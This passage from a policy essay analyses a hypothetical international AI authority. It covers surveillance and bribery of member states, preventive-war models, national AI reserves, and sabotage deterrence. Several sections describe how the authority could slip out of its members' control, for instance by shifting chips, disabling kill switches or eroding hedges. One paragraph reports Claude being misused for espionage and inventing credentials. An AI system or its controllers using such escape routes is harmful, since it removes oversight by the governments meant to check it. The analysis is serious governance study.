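Bribing governments is much cheaper when the authority knows which ones the coalition needs. In the example of the ten states, the authority had to buy off five of them at a cost of a little over 15. If it learned that only six states, the minimum needed, had agreed and that the other four would not replace a deserter, it could buy off just one, for a little over 3. It might also learn from intercepts which of the six was least committed and what that government wanted.

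Punishing only the organisers might take even less effort. The authority could delay chips or model access for one or two leading governments, which would warn the others and give them a reason to stay quiet. Chile finished negotiating a free-trade agreement with the United States in December 2002 and resisted the Iraq resolution before the agreement was signed. The two governments signed it in June 2003, a month after the United States signed a similar agreement with Singapore, which had supported the war. The Los Angeles Times reports that Chile also moved its UN ambassador, Juan Gabriel Valdés, to Argentina to improve relations with Washington.

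Under MacAskill's draft, formally stripping a state of its good standing would be a major decision, which four founders might be able to block to protect one another. But slowing a delivery or postponing a contract might count as an ordinary decision, which the United States could make alone.

The authority could also make the plan useless before the coalition carried it out, by copying its models to sites the plotters did not control, stockpiling chips, or replacing staff from the countries involved. It could do all this without accusing anyone. It could describe each step as routine security, and governments outside the plot might believe it.

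### What AI adds to the listener

The Black Chamber took between a day and two weeks to deliver a deciphered cable, depending on the cipher and the office's workload. By 2003 the difficulty was reading all the intercepted messages. It still is, though Winter-Levy pointed out that AI can help sort them. A model that reads every language at once could detect that officials from four suppliers had all begun asking their lawyers about the same clause, which a human analyst covering one country would probably miss.

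AI is also getting better at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The group got into only a few of them, and Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret. Later models such as Claude Mythos Preview need less human help, and an authority with a lead of several years could presumably do much more.

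The same tools help defenders, who can find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a foreign ministry today need not be badly outmatched. Strong encryption has also spread, and Miller notes that Crypto AG lost much of its importance once ordinary phone apps offered such encryption. But under the treaty, members would have no frontier AI of their own to defend them, and encryption cannot protect a message on a computer that somebody has already broken into.

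Most of this evidence is about collecting and sorting information. Predicting what a government will decide is a different problem, because the government may not know yet, as was true of some of the six governments in March 2003. An intercepted cable can reveal a minister's instructions, but the minister may change them after a bad poll or a phone call from a neighbouring government. Better AI would improve the forecasts but would not remove this uncertainty.

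### When being found out matters less

It is hard to act on a warning without revealing its source. Markle notes that the Allies left much of what they learned from German messages in the Second World War unused, for fear that Germany would change its ciphers. In 2003 Washington was less careful, and the six realized from its phone calls that somebody was listening. Valdés brought in security experts, who found a microphone aimed at his desk and taps on the mission's phones. Each time the authority considered breaking up a meeting, it would have to weigh the benefit against the risk of revealing its surveillance.

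False alarms could do the authority more damage. Suppose it watches 100 governments, five of which are plotting against it, and its system catches 90% of the plotters but also flags 10% of the innocent. It would flag four or five plotters and nine or ten innocent governments. If it then withdrew benefits from all of them, it would turn about ten innocent governments against it, and they would have no benefits left to lose by joining a coalition.

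Eavesdropping can also harm the eavesdropper if it is exposed years later. When the Black Chamber's former head, Herbert Yardley, published its secrets in 1931, many Japanese were furious, and Markle treats the affair as part of a steady worsening of relations with the United States. An authority that depended on its members' trust might have more to lose from such a scandal than Washington had.

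Many kinds of opposition do not need to be secret. France said openly in 2003 that it would veto the second resolution, and reading its cables did not change that. If the treaty let any four founders block a major decision, four who objected could say so in advance. Openness also helps with the problem in the ten-state example, where each government joins only if it expects others to. Hesitant governments can see from public commitments how many partners they would have, which they could not do if the coalition were secret.

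For this to work, the charter would have to protect dissent in practice. It could guarantee members' benefits during a dispute and let them meet without the authority's staff. It could also forbid the authority to spy on them, but international law already bans eavesdropping on UN diplomats, and that ban did not protect the six. Aguilar Zinser pointed out that nobody can know whether states are complying until a source reveals a violation. Guaranteed benefits would be a better safeguard, because members would notice at once if they stopped.

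An open coalition would be weakest if its plan depended on surprise. Four founders could publicly refuse to approve a new model without weakening their position. But if eight founders announced that they would cut the power to their data centres in June, the authority could move its work to Nevada in May.

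## Whether states would go to war before the gap became too wide

If the authority could move its work to Nevada, the eight founders would soon have much less to threaten it with. Governments that expected this would have a reason to act earlier, possibly before the authority had harmed anyone. Political scientists call a war preventive when one side starts it because it expects the other to be stronger later. States that feared the authority might see such a war as their last chance to check it. The authority might also start one against a member that was rebuilding its own AI programme.

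### How two sides can fail to reach a bargain

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided instead, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why sensible governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other, since each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. In 1904 Russia would not compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because it thought the Japanese would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff thought his forces had an even chance of winning if they attacked at once, but Japan could hardly explain this to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

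A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side has misjudged anything. The side that is growing stronger would like to promise good future terms to avoid being attacked now. But once it is stronger, it can get better terms for itself by threatening war, and nobody can make it keep the promise. The weakening side knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

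Fearon stresses that the weakening side may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. Members could therefore have a reason to fight the authority even if they were sure it would never invade anyone. They would only need to expect that in ten years it could charge whatever it liked for its models, or dictate the final treaty when the interim one expired.

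In 1914, Germany's leaders feared that Russia's growing army would soon let Russia act freely in the Balkans, which might break up their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have offered to leave the Balkans alone, but Fearon thinks the offer would not have been worth making because it was so obviously unenforceable. The fear made the Germans more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't blame the war on it alone, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

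### Fighting now or later

Suppose the members would win a war against the authority with probability q1 if they fought now and q2 if they fought later. The winner takes everything. The present is worth 1 and the whole future is worth F. War reduces the members' payoff by c whenever they fight it. The authority makes the offers, so later it will give the members just enough to stop them fighting.

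War now is worth q1(1 + F) − c to the members. If they wait, the most the authority can give them in the meantime is the whole of the present, worth 1. Later they will get what a war would then be worth to them, q2F − c. The cost appears on both sides and cancels, so war now pays if

q1 + F(q1 − q2) > 1

Suppose F is 9 and q1 is 0.5. If the members expect their chance of winning to fall to 0.45, the left side is 0.95 and they keep the peace. If they expect it to fall to 0.4, the left side is 1.4 and they fight, even though the authority has offered them everything it currently has.

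The more the future is worth, the smaller the drop in members' chance of winning needed to cause a war. If whoever controlled the authority could keep control permanently, F might be 99 instead of 9, and a drop of just over half a percentage point would be enough. But members that are already very weak will not fight. With F at 9, a war they have less than a 10% chance of winning is worth less than the bribe, even if waiting would leave them with no chance. War is therefore a danger mainly while the members are still fairly strong and expect a sharp drop.

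Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyses a similar dispute in which the weakening side makes the offers and so keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If both sides care enough about the future, war then pays only when the fall in its chance of winning is greater than

d / (1 − d)

where d is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If war destroys 5%, a fall of a little over 5 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 20%, the fall must exceed 25 points. If it destroys half, no fall is large enough. Members who had real control over the authority's terms would thus have less reason to attack it than members who could only accept or refuse them, even if both groups were losing strength at the same rate.

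### Attacking something the members partly own

An attack on the authority would destroy the attackers' own property. Founders that bombed its data centres would lose their dividends, the models their hospitals used, and chips they might have wanted for a rival project. Cutting the power would do far less damage, so a host government would probably try that first.

Karl Mueller, in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, counts many things short of war as preventive attacks, including cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations, and threats against researchers or investors. He points out that a government that would lose very little by attacking has little reason not to try, even when the attack will almost certainly fail. An authority with nine founders and dozens of sites might face many small attacks without any member deciding to go to war.

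The members would also have to agree on when to act. Suppose their chance of winning starts at 50% and falls by 15 points a year. With F at 9, war is worth fighting in the first year. If they spend three years debating it, their chance will be 5% and war will no longer be worth fighting. Governments that disagreed about how fast they were weakening would find it especially hard to decide in time, and those whose businesses were profiting from the authority's models would have a reason to believe the estimates that showed a slower decline.

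On the other hand, part-owners can have powers that an outside rival never has. In the example where a fall to 40% led to war, the members would have kept the peace if they could count on about a 44.5% chance of winning later. A kill switch that the authority could not disable, or a share of the chips on their own soil, might raise their chance by those few points. The power would have to last, because if a switch would probably stop working in five years, the members would have a strong reason to use it before then.

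Keeping those powers would cost money, and Powell shows that such costs can lead to war, because a state may find it cheaper to fight once than to pay for defences forever. Members that had to maintain spare power stations, inspectors and security engineers indefinitely might decide they would be better off closing the authority down.

### When leaders would attack

Two RAND researchers have applied this reasoning to the race for AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, their framework has four variables: what kind of shift in power a state expects, how well the available preventive actions would work, what the state would lose by taking them, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's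 lead to last.

The governments that founded the authority would probably believe most of this, since it is close to the usual case for having one. They might still not think conflict inevitable, because MacAskill's nine founders are democracies that have long cooperated. China and Russia, as outsiders, would probably judge the last variable quite differently.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, replaces "preventive war" with "preventive attacks" in this finding, which widens it to include acts such as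 a single raid.

This makes rebalancing dangerous, because the authority exists to preserve a monopoly and a member that restarted its AI programme would threaten it. The model suggests the same when the roles are reversed and the authority is deciding whether to attack. Suppose that the authority has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but expects this to fall to 60% once the member has rebuilt its programme and can dictate terms. With F at 9, the left side is 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6, well above 1. A fall of just over two percentage points would be enough, because a side that is very likely to win now gives up a great deal by waiting. The treaty might also make the attack lawful, as enforcement of the training limit. A nuclear-armed member would be in less danger than the others.

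Rival states outside the authority would have their own reasons to attack it early. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state which expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage would see a rival's project as a threat to its own existence, and might risk a limited strike in the hope that the war would stay limited. They argue that such a strike would be less likely if the rivals did not understand what was at stake, if the project was secret, or if the rivals thought they could win the race themselves. None of these conditions would hold for a treaty organisation that had declared its aim of building superintelligence first and was succeeding.

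Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. A government with this plan would want the authority's data centres intact, which would give it a reason not to attack them.

As Mueller says, leaders' beliefs matter more here than the facts do. RAND's crisis exercises give a small example. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who thought the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the American government's normal procedures. People behave differently when lives are at stake, but the pressure to skip procedures is still worrying because those procedures give officials a chance to question whether the advantage is real.

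### What might reassure the members

An authority that wanted to avoid war would have to convince its members that it would not exploit its future strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince its rivals of this, and most of the analysis also applies to an international authority. It identifies two main difficulties. The consequences of breaking a promise may seem serious today but matter little once the promiser is far richer and more powerful. The people who made the promise may also change their minds or leave office.

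Public promises are weak because an authority that no longer needed other governments would lose little by breaking them. Spending money to show good faith doesn't help much either, because an authority that planned to dominate its members would gain even more from avoiding a war than an honest one would, so it would spend at least as readily.

A deposit works better, because the owner loses it only by misbehaving. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could house a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. MacAskill's plan does some of this by putting half the data centres outside the United States. The deposit would need to grow with the authority, since chips that seem very valuable in the first year might be a trivial loss by the tenth. The authority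 might also be able to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so before the host could destroy them.

More ambitiously, the authority could try to make domination impossible, for example by training its AI to refuse any order that violated a state's sovereignty. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. Members would also have to verify that the authority had no secret model without the restriction, and that the restricted model would not help build a successor without it. Even then, the restricted model's ordinary research might produce inventions the authority could use as weapons.

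Fearon mentions that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, a European power that gained territory sometimes let its rivals take some too, so that they would have less reason to attack it. The authority could do something similar by giving its members the weights of its previous model whenever it finished a new one. Their chances in a future conflict would then fall more slowly. But this would spread dangerous AI, which the authority's founders created it to prevent, and anyone who thought that more dangerous than a tyrannical authority would oppose it.

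The members could also solve part of the problem themselves. Fearon notes that a weakening state would not need to fight now if it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. Operating licences that lapse unless governments renew them come close to such a commitment. The data centres would stop if governments did nothing, so the members would not need the courage to shut the authority down in a crisis.

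States are easier to reassure when they are unsure what is coming. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that rivals may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader will get one, or whether it would last. Suppose the members think there is only an even chance that their prospects will fall from 50% to 40%, and that they will otherwise stay the same. Their expected prospects are then 45%, for which the model gives a value of 0.95 and predicts peace. A fairly modest gesture might be enough to keep the peace.

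Openness about the authority's capabilities is risky because better information can make states more willing to fight. Powell objects to theories in which wars happen only because governments know too little. Britain became more willing to fight Hitler after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, because it was then more certain what kind of opponent he was. If inspectors discovered that the authority's next model would put it beyond anyone's control, publishing the finding might start a war that would not have happened if the members hadn't known, but it might also be the only warning they received.

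Others propose making the danger less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could get through the transition whoever reached AGI first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues favour. For members of the authority, resilience would mean being able to live with a hostile authority for some years, which would make it less risky to wait than it would otherwise be.

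### The Soviet Union and China

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons that it knew the Soviet Union was trying to end. Some Americans drew the conclusion that follows from the model. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy an untrustworthy country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. He thought the United States was unlikely to be so ruthless, and it did not attack the Soviet program.

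Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later the head of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to. The government disowned Matthews's speech, the Air Force suspended Anderson, and President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

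Truman's government also had practical reasons not to attack. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, considered a surprise attack and advised against it. Like the military committee that had studied the question in 1949, it said that bombing was unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender or to keep its army out of western Europe. It also said that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. In the model's terms, the chance of winning was too low, even though the United States still had far more atomic bombs. Before the Soviet test ended the American monopoly, American leaders had also thought they had more time.

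China's nuclear programme looked like an easier target. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also discussed raids with Taiwan's government, which was eager to help.

The State Department's planning staff then studied what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, who wrote the main study, concluded that a few Chinese weapons would not alter the balance of power much, because the United States would remain so much stronger. He also doubted that American intelligence had found all the important nuclear sites. On 15 September 1964, a month before China tested a bomb, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather allow a test than attack China alone and unprovoked.

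Washington had judged that the fall from q1 to q2 would be small, and its nearly 30,000 warheads supported that judgement. Members of the authority might have no such margin. Their situation is closer to Washington's failed approach to Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union both disliked the idea of a Chinese bomb, but they did not fear it equally at the same time. By 1969, when the Soviet Union sounded out American officials about attacking China's nuclear sites, the United States was no longer interested.

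### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Some states have attacked other countries' nuclear facilities. In a 2010 statistical study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined when states did this, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. It was more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policies differed widely. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that states would accept serious consequences for attacking if the threat seemed great enough.

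These results suggest that the authority's founders would be slow to attack it, at least while it looked like a joint project of friendly democracies. If it became openly tyrannical, it would start to resemble the typical target, but by then it might be too strong.

Attacks on nuclear programmes have a mixed record of stopping them. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium. Syria apparently did not try again after Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007.

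The attack on Iran in 2025 was far bigger. On 13 June Israel began bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists and commanders. On 22 June the United States dropped fourteen of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz, and fired missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back one to two years.

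Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. It suspended cooperation with international inspectors in July 2025, and at the end of the year the inspectors still could not verify where the uranium was. The first strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program but left inspectors knowing less about what remained of it. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a larger scale.

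An attack on the authority's data centres might have the same result. It would destroy chips, which are slow to replace, but copies of the models could survive on a few drives, and the researchers would remember how they had built them. Members would therefore need to follow a successful strike with inspections or more strikes, and stay united for years to do so. If the United States had captured the authority, they would also be fighting the world's strongest military power, which was on Israel's side when Israel attacked Iran.

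### Why states usually wait

Fearon cites Jack Levy's view that fear of decline is rarely enough by itself to cause a war. He also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor was right, his claim doesn't cover the shifts in power that passed without war. For example, the American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, and Britain chose to settle its disputes with the United States.

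The model leaves out several things that restrain governments. It assumes that leaders know how fast they are losing ground, but in 1949 the CIA misjudged the date of the first Soviet nuclear test by about four years. It omits voters, whom Truman had to consider. It also assumes that war does not damage what the winner gains. By Powell's formula, a war that destroyed a third of what the two sides were fighting over would make sense only if the weakening side expected its chances of winning to fall by more than 50 percentage points.

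Restraint of this kind would protect the authority as well as its members. Governments that hesitated to attack the Soviet Union under Stalin would presumably hesitate to attack an organisation that was curing diseases and paying dividends. They might be more willing to cut off its electricity, since that would kill fewer people and they could reverse it.

Decline can also be too gradual to provoke a war. If the members' chance of winning starts at 50% and falls by five points a year, the left side of the inequality is 0.95 in the first year, 0.90 in the second, and keeps falling. War is never worthwhile for them, and after ten years they have no chance of winning. Powell describes a related result of Fearon's about territory. If each concession shifts the military odds only slightly, the weaker state concedes repeatedly without fighting. War becomes likely only when a single concession shifts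 the odds sharply, as handing over a mountain pass might.

A demand that the authority's members give up their kill switches might well start a war, while a request to move another 2% of the chips to Nevada probably would not. An authority that wanted to escape its members' control without a fight would therefore start with the chips, and members that wanted to prevent this would have to decide in advance how many chips they could safely give up.

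## Whether national AI capacity and mutual vulnerability would keep the option open

A cautious government would decide what it had to keep before giving up any chips. It might retain national capacity, meaning enough chips, models, staff and skills to restart its own AI development. It might also insist on mutual vulnerability, meaning that the authority and its members can each do the other unacceptable harm. Either hedge could let members put off the choice between fighting and submitting. But a hedge is worth having only if it lasts as the authority's lead grows, members can use it without ruining themselves, the authority can't remove it, and it doesn't provoke an attack.

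### What a state could keep

Model weights are the cheapest part of national AI capacity to store, and a state could start with today's open-weight models. The files will not decay, so ten years later the models could still keep hospital records or check software for flaws. That would help a state that had lost access to the authority's models after refusing one of its demands. The stored models would be much less help to a state that wanted to match the authority's capability.

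Chips lose their value faster. If new chips double in speed every two years, a reserve of 100,000 will have the computing power of only 12,500 new ones after six years. Instead of paying for a separate reserve, a state could switch the data centres that serve its banks and hospitals to training in an emergency. Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, similarly distinguishes between nuclear weapons capacity that a state maintains on purpose and capacity that comes with its civilian industry. The civilian kind would be easier to fund, but its chips might carry the hardware locks that Aarne and Petrie describe, which would make them useless without a licence.

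Skills may be the hardest to keep. The United States stopped making plutonium cores for warheads in 1989 and did not make another for its stockpile until 2007. Ford also mentions that American engineers struggled in the early 2000s to remake an unusual material used in the W76 warhead. These were old designs that nobody was trying to improve, whereas an AI researcher who stopped work for five years would have to learn a different field. A national laboratory could keep its people in practice by training models just below the treaty's limit of 10^27 operations. But it would need a budget every year, and Ford expects legislators to neglect a programme meant to stay dormant. He thinks dictatorships could sustain one more easily.

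### What national programmes had in 2026

Apart from the United States, MacAskill's founding countries were stronger in AI skill than in computing power, as were several other European countries. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 6 × 10^24 operations, less than 1% of the treaty's limit. The French company Mistral trained a much larger model on 3,000 chips.

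At the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^27 operations takes 290,000 chips 100 days. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 chips of roughly that speed and would need more than fourteen years for the same run. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 similar chips and would need a little over three years. Better algorithms would reduce the operations needed for a given capability, but they would do so for the authority too.

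South Korea had the most ambitious plans. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply its government and four of its largest companies with more than 260,000 chips over several years. If these were twice as fast as the chips in the example and worked as one cluster, they could reach the limit in about two months, while the government's own 50,000 would take nearly ten months. A national stock of this size would be a serious reserve, but South Korea could not easily replace the chips if the United States had captured the authority, because Nvidia is American and has most of them made in Taiwan.

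The United States and China could restart much faster than any other state. American capacity would be extremely valuable against directors who had gone rogue. But if the United States captured the authority, the other founders would have only their own reserves and would do better to pool them.

### Latent nuclear arsenals

Nuclear strategists have argued for decades about whether the ability to build a weapon can substitute for having one. Jonathan Schell proposed in *The Abolition* (1984) that states should destroy their nuclear weapons but remain able to make more. As McFarlane (1984) explained in a review of the book, a state that decided to use nuclear weapons would then need months or years to get them. If a rival cheated, a government could rearm in that time. In letters to The New York Review of Books that October, a reader said Schell hoped that rearming could take about a month.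 Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, replied that no country could rearm that fast once it had got rid of everything.

In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2009) argues that it would be dangerous if states could quickly rebuild nuclear weapons after abolishing them. He compares such a state to Switzerland, which did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Whether a country "has" the bomb would then depend on how many weapons it could produce and how soon. Schelling concludes that every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, because each government would expect the others to start building weapons and would hurry to build its own. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' rebuilding sites, or threaten to unless they let in its inspectors.

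Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, observes that this argument assumes nuclear weapons seem so powerful that nobody could resist building them in a crisis. Schelling himself counts some eight wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, and he attributes much of that restraint to a taboo. AI has no comparable taboo. A government could restart a training run without killing anyone, and many of its citizens might approve.

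Schell's plan also assumed that everyone had disarmed. Under the AI treaty, members would give up frontier AI but the authority would keep it, so the authority would already have the capability that members were trying to rebuild. National reserves would therefore protect members better against one another than against the authority. If Canada secretly trained a forbidden model, the other founders could restart their programmes, and the prospect of this might deter Canada. In a later chapter, *The Power of Abolition*, Schell acknowledges that if a great power such as Russia broke an abolition agreement, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm. Members facing the authority would be in much the same position, and the authority's AI would also keep improving.

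### Rebuilding while the frontier moves

Reconstitution time, the time a state would need to turn its retained capacity into a frontier system, depends mainly on what the state has kept. A training run takes about 100 days, so a state with working data centres and practised staff might finish in four months. A state with its chips in storage would need about eight months, because it would also have to build a data centre, which took xAI 122 days in 2024 for its first 100,000 chips. A state that still had to buy chips and find electricity might need 18 months or more.

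An old bomb design still works, so the atomic plan of 1946 could rely on a year's warning. In AI, the authority would be further ahead by the time the state finished. If its capability doubles every *T* months and reconstitution takes *R* months, then it grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(R/T)

| What the state has kept | Reconstitution time | Authority doubles every 18 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
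| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working data centres and staff | 4 months | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Staff, with chips in storage | 8 months | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Staff but few chips | 18 months | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |

While the state spent 18 months rebuilding, the authority would become twice as capable if progress were slow, or eight times as capable if its capability doubled every six months. Both figures are optimistic for the state, because they assume that it rebuilds to the level the authority had reached when the state decided to restart. If the state could only reach the authority's level from two years before that decision, the gap at the faster rate would be 16 times larger, or 128-fold. Theft could reduce the gap, and a reserve of chips would let the state run whatever it stole.

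A state would have to rebuild its AI capacity within the authority's doubling time to keep the authority from more than doubling its capability in the meantime. Once the authority doubled every three months, even the 100-day training run would take too long. Retained capacity would therefore stop helping a state match the authority just when the authority's lead became most frightening. It might still help a state refuse to comply, because nobody knows what an eightfold lead would be worth in a conflict, and a state with its own older models and some nuclear-armed submarines might find such a lead tolerable.

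### Leverage and exposure

A reserve could be useful even if a state never restarted its programme. Volpe, who wrote with Vaynman about AI cartels, has also studied how weaker states used the ability to build nuclear weapons to win concessions from superpowers. In an NPS Foundation interview, *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, he explains that a state's leverage rises and then falls as its capacity grows, because a state with very little capacity can't credibly threaten to build a bomb and one that has nearly finished can't credibly promise to stop. New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*, a summary of his 2023 book, places the best results in between, at about the point where a state can produce fissile material.

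The AI equivalent might be a state that could exceed the training limit within a few months but had plainly not begun. Because the authority exists to prevent this, it might offer the state cheaper access to its models or a larger share of the profits, but it would be unlikely to dissolve itself in exchange for restraint. The moving frontier is a problem here too, because a reserve that stays the same size moves towards the weak end of Volpe's curve. The state would have to keep enlarging its reserve, which would look a lot like running a secret programme.

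A dormant AI reserve would also be easy to attack. In *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, Ford (2011) points out that an enemy can remove a missile on a patrolling submarine only by destroying the missile or the submarine. An enemy can keep a disassembled warhead out of use by stopping any one of the steps needed to assemble it and fit it to a missile. He calls these "showstopper" targets. Restarting an AI programme might depend on chips, electricity, cooling, weights, software and staff. If each independently had a 90% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all six survived would be only about 53%. An independent backup for each would raise that to 94%, but twelve sites are harder to hide and to pay for than six. Inspectors who confirmed that a reserve was dormant would also learn where it was.

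The authority could often remove a reserve without attacking it. It could hire away the best engineers at triple their salaries, or sell members chips that ran only with its permission. It could also stop the practice runs by lowering the training limit. A government that objected to any of this would have to explain why it wanted to be ready to break the treaty. If it did restart, it would become the kind of target that Burdette and Demelash expect a monopolist to attack. Retained capacity would be safest where other members had similar reserves and the treaty openly allowed them, since the authority would have no reason to single out one country.

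### Deterrence by sabotage

Members could prepare to slow the authority down instead of catching up with it. This threat is the basis of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's idea that states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. A state might first corrupt a training run, then attack the data centre's computers, and bomb the data centre only if everything else had failed. If every state expects sabotage, none should make such a bid.

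MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other after being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that MAIM instead relies on pre-emption and doesn't need retaliation. The saboteurs also don't have to identify themselves, because a project's owner can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will discourage dangerous projects for some years, until governments can verify one another's restraint.

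Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that the threat would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme the rivals wreck. It might as well carry on and hope. Suppose that success is worth V, that sabotage works with probability p, and that it costs the owner K beyond the loss of the project itself. The threat deters only if

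pK > (1 − p)V

With V at 100 and a 90% chance that the sabotage works, K has to be more than 11 for the threat to deter the owner. If the owner loses nothing extra from sabotage, the threat never deters, however reliable it is. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still be useful. The owner would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods, and if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn what it intended. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to gain time and information, but in making it they concede that a determined state might not stop.

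### Where members would draw the line

Governments know when a nuclear attack has begun. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI progress offers no equally clear event, so the leader in AI could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth fighting over. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's inventors acknowledge.

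Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line that a state crosses when large numbers of AI systems design the next generation without human help. They also think a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have hinted that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has objected that automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this takes months or years.

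Whoever is right about the speed, a line drawn at automated research would not work against the authority. MacAskill's project is supposed to build AGI and then superintelligence, so such research might be its ordinary, lawful business. Members would instead have to watch for signs that the authority was escaping control, such as a disabled kill switch, a locked door during an inspection, or more than an agreed share of the chips in one country. These would be much easier to recognise than a dangerous level of intelligence, and members, unlike rival states, would have inspectors on the spot. But a well-behaved authority could become too strong to resist without showing any of these signs.

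### Sabotage as the authority grows

Sabotage gains less time as progress speeds up. If the authority's computing power normally doubles every six months and members destroy half of it, the authority needs six months to recover. Destroying 90% gains about 20 months. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same attacks gain three months and ten. (Chips may well take longer than this to replace.)

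The targets may also become harder to hit. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, argues that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to spread training across several sites or build underground. But Hendrycks and Khoja think current data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money that a company can't spare while its competitors are catching up.

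That last point applies to a race, but the authority would have no competitors. It could spend two years on better walls, spare sites and more secure software without losing its lead, and its members might even vote to fund the work to keep thieves out. Unless the treaty limited such protection, the authority could gradually remove this hedge for respectable reasons.

Attackers would also face retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy review of 2018, which they say allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore accept American superintelligence rather than risk attacking it. *Against racing to AGI*, which is more favourable to deterrence, warns that if projects became resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Smaller founders could not threaten missile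 strikes on sites in Nevada.

A host state could cut off the authority's electricity with far less risk of ruin than if it launched a missile, because it could turn the electricity back on. The cut could still be ruinous if the authority withdrew its services in response and the country's hospitals had no other AI models to run.

### Whose data centres should be safe

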